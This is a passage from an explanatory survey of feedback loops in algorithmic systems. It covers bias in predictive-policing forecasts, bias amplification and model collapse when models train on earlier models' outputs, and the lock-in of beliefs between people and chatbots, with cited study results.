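Ensign and colleagues' proposed correction is to draw a second ball when the officer discovers a crime, and to add a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% but A gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw is black 10% of the time, so 9 of A's discoveries go into the urn, and red 90% of the time, so 9 of B's do too. In general, a red ball goes in with probability x·λ_A·(1−x) and a black one with probability (1−x)·λ_B·x, where x is A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The patrol shares cancel, so the new balls arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B. Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When the data also include residents'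 reports, only the discoveries go through the second draw.

In the example the filter discards 82 of every 100 discoveries, so the estimates are noisier. The filter also works without any change to the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's published model for a simulated year, 300 times. The unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true crime shares. With the filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the true shares but were still very noisy.

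The correction depends on strong assumptions. The operator has to know how likely each area was to get a patrol. Patrols must not change the amount of crime. Discoveries and reports must each track crime equally well in both areas. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction might fail without this last assumption, and they see considerable evidence against it. If both areas have the same amount of crime, but officers in A stop and search twice as many people and so discover twice as large a share of it, the corrected urn will settle at two to one.

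### The dispute over which crimes count

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it does not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drug crime because of the survey data and that their argument applies to any police records not adjusted for uneven recording. Isaac (2018) adds in *Human in the Loop* that journalists had found emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company could predict for the San Francisco police.

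The data that goes into the model matters more than who said what in a sales email. Police mostly find drug possession by looking for it, whereas victims report burglaries. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems use crimes that victims report. That puts these systems near the top of the table above, where the loop is weak. PredPol's defenders are right on this point, and the Oakland result can't be applied to a burglary forecast without further evidence.

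A forecast can still be unfair when the loop is weak, because victims in some areas call the police less often than victims elsewhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, generated synthetic crimes for the districts of Bogotá and then deleted some to match each district's reporting rate. Two forecasting models, one a simple moving average, placed too few hot spots in districts where victims report less.

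In the urn model, patrols would not fix this. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but residents of A report 60% of it and residents of B only 30%. With equal rates of discovery, Δ is zero and the equation reduces to x = r_A/(r_A + r_B), or two thirds, whatever the weight on discovery. Officers follow the reports, so their discoveries arrive in the same two-to-one ratio. The correction would help somewhat by making discoveries count equally for both areas, but the unequal reports would remain.

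### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

Akpinar and colleagues left patrols out of their simulation. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) included them in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, and also asked what the software should be compared with. Many forces used hot spots policing before predictive policing, and this practice, which sends patrols to wherever recorded crime is densest, has the same feedback loop.

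Semsar and colleagues treated 207,447 Baltimore crime records as the complete list of crimes. Starting on 1 January 2019, their simulation assigned officers to neighbourhoods each day, using only the crimes recorded up to then. Each officer present had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood. The scenarios also differed in whether there were 40 or 400 officers and whether the data included all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The simulation compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of records and the other using a year or more.

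Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight scenarios, meaning that its patrols led to the detection of the largest share of crimes. It was also the fairest between Black and White neighbourhoods in six, measured by comparing each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, compared with six for hot spots policing with a short memory and three for the version with a long memory. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most of the measures. By the last day, the long-memory version was the most accurate in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the fairness ranking might also change in a longer run.

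The direction of the bias depended on the training data. PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults, but in most scenarios towards White ones, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, when trained on all crimes. A loop of this kind reinforces whatever the records over-represent, regardless of group.

In some scenarios the racial gap shrank. In each of these, the group that started with fewer police was the one gaining them. Such a gap may close and then reopen with the other group more heavily policed, so a few months of improvement are poor evidence that a system is correcting itself.

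The simulation left out several things that would matter in the real Baltimore. It used a crime database shaped by past policing, applied the same 40% reporting rate to every neighbourhood, and assumed that patrols had no effect on crime. The pattern of real crime also shifted during the year, so feedback may not fully explain each trend.

### What researchers have observed in cities

The only randomised trial that compares arrests by ethnic group took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the three researchers who reported the arrest results, Brantingham and Mohler, were founders of PredPol. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol in their spare time on shift. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know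 which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when analysts chose the boxes and days when the algorithm did. In the Southwest division, for example, police arrested 1,887 Black, 843 Latino and 110 White people on analyst days, and 1,818, 811 and 73 on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The algorithm's boxes had far more reported crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

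The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' choices did, but it provides little evidence about the feedback loop. Ethnic shares of arrests can stay the same while patrols concentrate on fewer and fewer streets, and the study did not track where patrols went over the months. Crimes recorded on an algorithm day were presumably available to the analyst the next morning, so any distortion that built up in the records would affect both kinds of day, and the comparison would not reveal it. The model also learned from reported crimes, so the extra arrests in the boxes were never fed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

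*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019 a large American jurisdiction changed the list of crimes that PredPol used. The software kept computing the boxes it would have chosen under the old list, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri compared these hidden boxes with similar ones that officers had seen before the change. Showing a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in a shift, or nearly 30%. It also raised calls about gunshots by just over 0.5 per 1,000, roughly doubling them, perhaps because people are more likely to report shots when police are nearby.

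Most of these crimes were inputs to the forecast, so patrols produced negative feedback by deterring burglaries and robberies, and positive feedback by increasing gunshot calls. The fall in burglaries and robberies was more than five times the rise in gunshot calls, so a patrol probably reduced the number of crimes recorded in its box, whereas the urn model assumes that a patrol increases it. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents went up, and the additional arrests in those incidents fell disproportionately on Black people. Traffic incidents were not an input in this jurisdiction, but if they had been, the feedback could have been much closer to what the urn model describes.

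*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) also reports deterrence in Pittsburgh, where patrols in predicted hot spots were switched on and off by the week for a year. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the hot spots that got patrols, and there was no sign of excess arrests. The researchers warn that this depended on a community-oriented style of policing. But deterrence also distorts the records, because a patrol that works makes its area look safer than it would be without the patrol, as with the sepsis warning in the previous section.

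The largest body of evidence on how real forecasts are distributed comes from The Markup, a news organisation that analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police forces. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger Black and Latino populations than their jurisdictions as a whole. This pattern is consistent with the Oakland simulation, but it could also arise without feedback if the forecasts reproduced uneven historical data. In the 11 forces that released arrest data, arrest rates in a predicted area were the same whether or not PredPol had flagged it that day. Only one force supplied more than a few days of records on whether officers had followed the predictions, and those records were too sparse to trust.

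Without data on where officers went, researchers cannot trace how forecasts affect patrols, how those patrols affect crime records, and how those records affect the next forecasts. They are also losing places where they might have studied this. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, and Oakland's city council banned predictive policing in January 2021.

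## Training on the outputs of earlier models

A photo tagger or text generator can change its later training data directly, whereas a police forecast does so indirectly, through its effect on where officers patrol. If people post photos with tags that a model suggested, and developers later collect those photos from the web to train a new model, the new model learns from the old one's tags. This loop can increase bias, which here means the gap between how often something appears in a model's output and in human-made data. It can also make models' outputs less varied.

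### Bias that grows without a loop

A model can exaggerate a bias in its training data even before its own output is used for training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking photographs in the training data, but the model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of new cooking photographs. Averaged over activities, the majority gender's share was 5 percentage points higher in the model's predictions than in the training data. For activities where that share already exceeded 70%, the average increase was 7.2 points.

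Uncertainty alone can produce this effect. If a photograph doesn't clearly show who is cooking, "woman" is the safer guess, and the model makes the same guess every time. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that even the most accurate possible classifier can amplify bias when the evidence in each example is weaker than the knowledge of which class is more common. Any correction then reduces accuracy, though the reduction can be small. Zhao and colleagues required the model's predictions, taken together, to stay close to the gender ratios in the training data, which removed about 40% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy.

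Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticised the measure behind these figures for mixing different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group is, and proposed a replacement. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used that replacement in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They inverted some of the images in standard collections to create two artificial groups, inverted and not inverted, and controlled how closely group went with class. Their models amplified partial biases but had nothing to amplify when the data had no bias or a total one. Models of intermediate capacity amplified bias least. Models amplified the bias heavily early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and dampened it when the class was easier. Amplification was lowest with a regularisation penalty nearly three times as strong as the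 one that gave the highest accuracy.

### Bias that grows over rounds

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the feedback loop with photographs of health workers that give no clue to the person's job. Two thirds are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". A classifier that always picks the most likely label therefore labels every new photograph "nurse". If adding these photographs doubles the size of the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first classifier.

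In their general version, developers start with a set of human-labelled examples. Each round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. The developers keep all the old data and retrain on everything. Let δ be the largest average gap between a model's bias and the bias of the data it learned from, whatever labels those data carry. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method with a small δ "uniformly faithful". The preprint of their paper uses the term "consistent calibration" for the same property. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's expected bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

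(m + k)/m · δ

Let g = k/(m + k) be the model-labelled share of the new data. Then m/(m + k) is 1 − g, and the bound becomes δ/(1 − g). This is the equilibrium of the video site's equation, with g as the loop gain and δ as the constant push. A share g of the new data carries the current model's bias, and each retraining can add another δ. The bound is 2δ if models label half of the new data and 5δ if they label 80%. If people stop labelling altogether, there is no bound.

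The bound approaches this limit slowly because the old data remain in the dataset. In two of the experiments, each round added 5,000 examples to an initial 50,000. With an 80% model-labelled share, the bound is still only about 2.5δ after 90 rounds, when the dataset is ten times its original size.

The first of these experiments used small pictures, half of them of dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 0.3 points with 50%. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown. A developer who refused to retrain the model would have avoided the very small bias but missed the larger gain in accuracy.

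The second experiment used the same collection of photographs as Zhao and colleagues, and looked at activities in which women were the majority. Women made up 70% of the people in the human labels and 90% in the first model's predictions, so δ was at least 20 points. After 16 rounds, women's share of the predictions was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied 50%. Activities in which men were the majority became more male over the same rounds. The first model added 20 points before any feedback, and the feedback loop added only 5 to 7 more.

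For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, to continue sentences, and compared two ways of producing its output. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the more likely candidates. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Human continuations averaged 0.1 quotation marks. Over the rounds, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, and the beam search increase exceeded the estimated bound. Beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make it too low. An amplified bias is not always harmful, since beam search also lowered toxicity from 14.5% to 11.5%, further from the 23% in the human text.

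Training the beam-search model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. A model that fits its training data this closely tends to reproduce the data's variety even without sampling. But the longer-trained model wrote less coherent text and copied from its training data more than twice as often.

### Why repeated copying loses variety

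*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses "model collapse" for a process in which models trained on earlier models' output represent the original data less and less accurately. In early collapse, rare cases begin to disappear. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

A simple example with a Gaussian (bell) curve shows the mechanism. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, fits the curve by estimating the mean and the variance, and draws 100 new heights from it. The researcher then discards the old heights, fits a new curve to the new ones, and repeats the process. Chance makes each estimate of the variance a little too high or too low. The possible errors in each round average to zero, so the loop gain for the variance is 1 on average, and, as with the police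 urn, nothing pulls the variance back to its true value.

However, the errors multiply from round to round, so equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the starting value. With 100 heights per round, the typical variance shrinks by about 1% a round, to 36% of the original after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. At 36%, if the centre hasn't moved, the share of people more than two original standard deviations from the average falls from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

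The average variance across many such chains does not fall, because enormous growth in a few chains offsets the decline in the others. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse within a single chain, since developers of large models cannot afford to train many chains and average them.

Rare words and facts can disappear entirely. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 outputs will not contain it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the phrase, and neither can later models trained only on its outputs.

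Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's continuations of the original text. Models trained without any of the original data still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, one ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

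The experiment is weaker evidence for the Gaussian mechanism than it looks, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text by beam search, whereas the theory assumes random sampling. Beam search also made repetition grow in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, and the models got worse. But that penalty also forces a model towards less likely text, so the test does not separate the effects of sampling error from those of the generation method.

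### Keeping the old data

Real datasets usually grow, and the old data stay in them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with accumulating them. For a linear model, the expected error after n rounds is

replaced: c · n

accumulated: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c · π²/6

Here c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of examples added per round. Under accumulation, the batch added in round n is 1/n of the dataset, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If developers instead discard all older data and train on ever larger datasets from the newest model, the error still grows, though slowly.

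| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Newest model's output, growing size | 1 | about 2.9 | about 5.2 | none |
| Everything so far, including the original | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Prediction error rose when they replaced earlier data with model outputs, and stayed level or fell when they added the outputs to the earlier data. The "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test measured drift from those stories, not from human writing. In image generators trained on faces, accumulation slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

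The kind of error may explain part of this difference. The bound of 1.64 assumes random noise, which partly cancels from round to round. If every model instead errs in the same direction by δ, as a classifier that favours "nurse" does, and people add no new data, the total bias after n rounds is δ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This is 2.9δ after ten rounds and 5.2δ after 100, and it grows without limit. Accumulating data prevents collapse from random error, but it only slows the build-up of a constant bias.

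*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) also finds that the guarantee against collapse is conditional for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Under the usual statistical assumptions, accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data stays in the training set.

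A pipeline can also fail before it fits the final model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines pipelines that first discard variables that look irrelevant, as in a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements on 71 samples. Labels from earlier models can change which variables look relevant, and no later fit can recover a dropped variable. Accumulating data helps if the right variables still rank highest in the combined data, but if the ranking has reversed, more data of the same kind only make the wrong ranking more certain.

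### Adding fresh data

New human data stabilise this loop, just as borrowers unaffected by the model stabilised the bank's. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates the effect for image generators that turn random noise into pictures step by step. If a share α of each training set is new human data, an error made r rounds ago shrinks to (1 − α)^(2r) times its original size. The loop gain is 1 − α, and the exponent includes a 2 because the measure of error behaves like a squared quantity.

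After five generations, 35% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, but only 0.1% with 50%. If every generation makes the same small error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data, 1.33 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%. In a simulation over 20 generations, the output scattered widely at 10%, degraded moderately at 50% and stayed stable at 90%. Fresh data therefore limit the damage, but the error never disappears while each generation adds more. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the common practice of stopping the generating process slightly early introduces such errors and is enough by itself to make successive models drift, even with fresh data in every generation.

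The amount of fresh data needed depends on the goal. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares may not be enough. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model may still be good, and it need not get worse with each generation.

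When models learn from one another, the share of human data in a model's training set is not enough to predict whether it will collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if the model that produced the data learns only from stable sources. It collapses if any chain of training data leads back to a model with no stable source.

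Developers have to know which data are fresh to measure or control the fresh share. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they worried about training on it, but a watermark identifies only the output of systems whose makers add one.

### Filtering what the models produce

Developers can also check synthetic data and keep only what passes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. When an outside verifier rejected poor images, the generator eventually produced digits that looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality and variety fell sharply. The verifier added information that the 500 images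 did not contain.

In one theoretical analysis, a model repeatedly trained on outputs filtered by a verifier moves toward the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 improves but settles at 11. One that starts at 10.3 also settles at 11, so it ends up worse than it began. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model reaches 11, but the model still settles there. Verification therefore prevents lasting damage only if the verifier is unbiased, and a model that judges its own answers can confirm its own mistakes.

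A narrow verifier can reduce variety even if every item it accepts is good. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that each have little data and filter synthetic examples against their own records. An example that is unusual at one hospital but common elsewhere would fail that hospital's check, and repeated filtering like this causes the collapse it is meant to prevent.

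Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image generators trained on their own output made new pictures at first, but after several rounds could only copy their training images. The overall spread of the pictures changed little, but they formed tight clusters that were easy to memorise. Choosing training images that differed widely from one another slowed the shift to copying and improved the pictures.

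### How serious the problem is

Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose team included Schaeffer, took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

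Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because the most alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data. They also point out that total collapse can be slow. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample from the previous one, the number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size. With a quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

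That calculation is reassuring about common material but much less so about rare material. If a sample would contain a fact once on average, there is a 37% chance that the sample leaves it out, however large the sample is. If it would contain the fact five times on average, the chance is 0.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how fast. Such losses could fall hardest on minority groups, whose language and circumstances appear less often in the data, and might barely change a model's average error.

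Public evidence about current training practice is thin. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that leading developers keep their old human data, filter more carefully than before and train on growing datasets in which the human share is falling. Meta's Llama training datasets did grow, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version to 15 trillion for the third. Developers also produce training text on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes an Nvidia tool for making synthetic data, cites a guide to generating trillions of tokens and work on invented personas for training Nvidia's Nemotron models. Yi and colleagues write that developers rarely use synthetic data without filtering it.

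These practices are far from the experiments that replaced all the training data with model outputs, so a rapid general collapse looks unlikely. Shared biases could still grow slowly, and rare material could gradually disappear. To estimate either risk, an outsider would need to know what share of each new training set came from earlier models, including text collected from the web by accident, and how much that text differs from human writing after people have chosen which outputs to post.

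## People and models that learn from each other

People's posts depend partly on what they have read, some of which now comes from models. Suppose a gardener notices fewer slugs around some coffee grounds and says so online. A chatbot trained on the post later tells the gardener that coffee grounds keep slugs away. The gardener takes this as a second opinion, grows more confident and writes a firmer post, which enters the next training set. The original observation now counts as two or three, although no one has made a new one.

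This loop includes people's beliefs as well as the training data, so it can narrow what people think or want even if the model never collapses in the sense described in the previous section.

### Evidence counted twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put the gardener's mistake into equations. N agents, one of which is a language model, all try to estimate the same unknown number, and each takes a noisy measurement in every round. Agent i's private estimate μᵢ is the average of its own measurements. The precision pᵢ of that estimate is the reciprocal of its variance, and it grows with every measurement. The agent also receives the others' overall estimates νⱼ with their precisions qⱼ, and combines everything in proportion to precision:

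qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σ wᵢⱼ·qⱼ(t)

νᵢ(t+1) = [pᵢ(t+1)·μᵢ(t+1) + Σ wᵢⱼ·qⱼ(t)·νⱼ(t)] / qᵢ(t+1)

The weights wᵢⱼ make up the trust matrix. A report with a weight of 1 is taken at face value, one with a weight of 0.1 counts at a tenth of its stated precision, and one with a weight of 0 is ignored. In the case relevant here, the language model gives each of the N−1 users a weight of λ1, each user gives the language model a weight of λ2, and users do not hear from one another.

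When information passes from the users to the language model and back, its weight is multiplied by the loop gain, (N−1)λ1λ2, where N−1 is the number of users and λ1 and λ2 are the weights the two sides give each other's reports. Qiu and colleagues prove that the overall estimates converge on the true value if the gain is at most 1, and almost surely do not if it is above 1. With 100 users and one language model, the gain reaches this threshold when both weights are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A false belief can therefore become permanent, which they call lock-in, even if both sides discount each other's reports by almost 90%.

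The threshold follows from the arithmetic in the video site example. Users combine their private measurements with the language model's report again in every round. After n trips round the loop, a measurement therefore has a weight of 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ in the users' combined estimate, where g is the gain. At a gain of 0.9, the weight levels off at 10. Old measurements all end up with the same weight, so their average is still right, but everyone is far too confident in it. At a gain of 1.1, the weight keeps growing. A measurement that has gone round 50 times counts about 1,280 times as much as a new one, and the measurements from the first ten trips keep about 61% of the total weight forever. In simulations at this gain, every run settled on a false value.

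The result depends on users treating the language model as an independent source. A user who knew which part of the model's report came from earlier user reports could subtract that part, so that each measurement counted only once. Developers make a similar mistake if they treat users' feedback as uninfluenced by the model. Users' private estimates remain correct in the long run because each contains only that user's own measurements.

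A chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily have a gain above 1, because the weight given to each person usually falls as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues remark that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If training averages users' opinions, with weights that add up to 1, the gain is λ2. Lock-in then requires users to give the language model's reports more weight than even the reports' stated precision would justify. Fact-checking and anything the language model learns independently of human opinions also work against lock-in.

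### Simulated opinions and real conversations

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with views on a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model simulated an authority that summarised all 100 views for them. The agents had instructions on how far to trust this authority, whose only information came from them. On all four questions tested, the agents' views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

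Double counting alone would not produce that shift, because a weighted average of views centred on 0.5 should stay near 0.5. The language model's biases, or a tendency to favour the stronger claim when summarising, probably contributed. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation did not test whether such evidence would have changed their views.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They excluded conversations that looked automated and sorted 5.4 million concepts from the corpus into a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 means the smallest cluster containing two concepts chosen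 at random from the set typically covers a thousandth of the tree.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that some increases may come from people learning to use the models for more things. They also looked for a sudden change of trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend turned downwards each time. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis linked the switches to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not among them (p = 0.07).

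A downward turn on a release date suggests that the new version affected what people wrote, or who used it and for what, but it does not show a loop. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities, its tone and the requests it refuses, and any of these could change people's messages even if the developer had trained it on no user data. To show that users' messages also influence the model, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in whether their training included recent users' messages. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their beliefs.

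Similarity between people and models is also weak evidence that they learn from each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors already had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT existed, so the models had presumably picked up the bias from human writing. Timing can help show which influenced the other. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites a study in which words such as "delve" and "crucial" suddenly became more common in medical abstracts after the release of public chatbots, and the rise was sharper than the vocabulary changes caused by the pandemic. This is good evidence that models influence people's published text, which is half of a feedback loop.

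### Small biases that grow between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

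The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Noise in the answers caused this. A classifier trained on correct labels with a bias of 3 percentage points reproduced that bias exactly, while one trained on random labels with the same bias chose "more sad" every time. This is the amplification without a loop described in the previous section.

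Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. In each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their initial answers, a large effect (0.84 standard deviations). That share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying.

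Human partners had no such effect. People who learned the task from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not above that group's rate by more than the margin of error. When they served as partners for new participants, the rate hardly changed. Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels to test whether the answers or the name "AI" made the difference.

| Partner's answers came from | Participants believed it was | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
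|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | a person | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | a person | no significant change | 11% |

Both the answers and the label mattered, but the label had a stronger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. This fits the assumption in Qiu and colleagues' model that users see a machine as an impartial third party.

The effect was smaller in other tasks. In one, people estimated the percentage of dots moving right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by 25 points. Their own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and reached 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. People correctly recognised its influence but underestimated the influence of the biased one. In a third experiment, with 100 participants, one group looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator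 Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards this group picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The control group, which saw abstract patterns, went from 28% to 27%.

In the face experiment, one pass through the loop increased a bias of 3 points to between 6 and 11 points, a gain well above 1. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on the newly biased people's responses, so the effect of a second pass is unknown. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. It might fade quickly, because people who did the task alone lost their initial bias within a few blocks.

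Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people in hiring experiments mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a German study of AI-assisted student writing that found no gender bias in the students' texts, but it also found no significant bias in the AI's suggestions for students to pick up. A loop can also run inside one long conversation, without retraining. Dohnány et al. argue that chatbots' tendencies and people's cognitive biases can reinforce each other and strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users.

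### When users' tastes change as well

People also influence models by choosing among their outputs. If users keep the pictures they like and developers train the next generator on those, the generator moves towards the users' taste. Earlier theory assumed that this taste was fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it drift towards whatever the generator produces. The share of each kind of item then follows

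next share = (1−η) · reference share + η · current share · H

Here η is the fraction of the training data that users selected from the generator's output, and the rest is a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs. H is above 1 for items that match users' current preferences better than average. After each round, the preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average output.

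Suppose there are no reference data, the generator starts by making equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and users prefer cats by 0.1 on the model's reward scale. With many candidates and the selectivity used in the main experiments, each round multiplies the ratio of cats to dogs by about 1.65. The share of cat pictures rises from 50% to 62%, 73% and then 82% over three rounds, even if users' tastes stay the same. If their tastes also shift towards what the generator produces, the preference for cats grows and the share rises faster.

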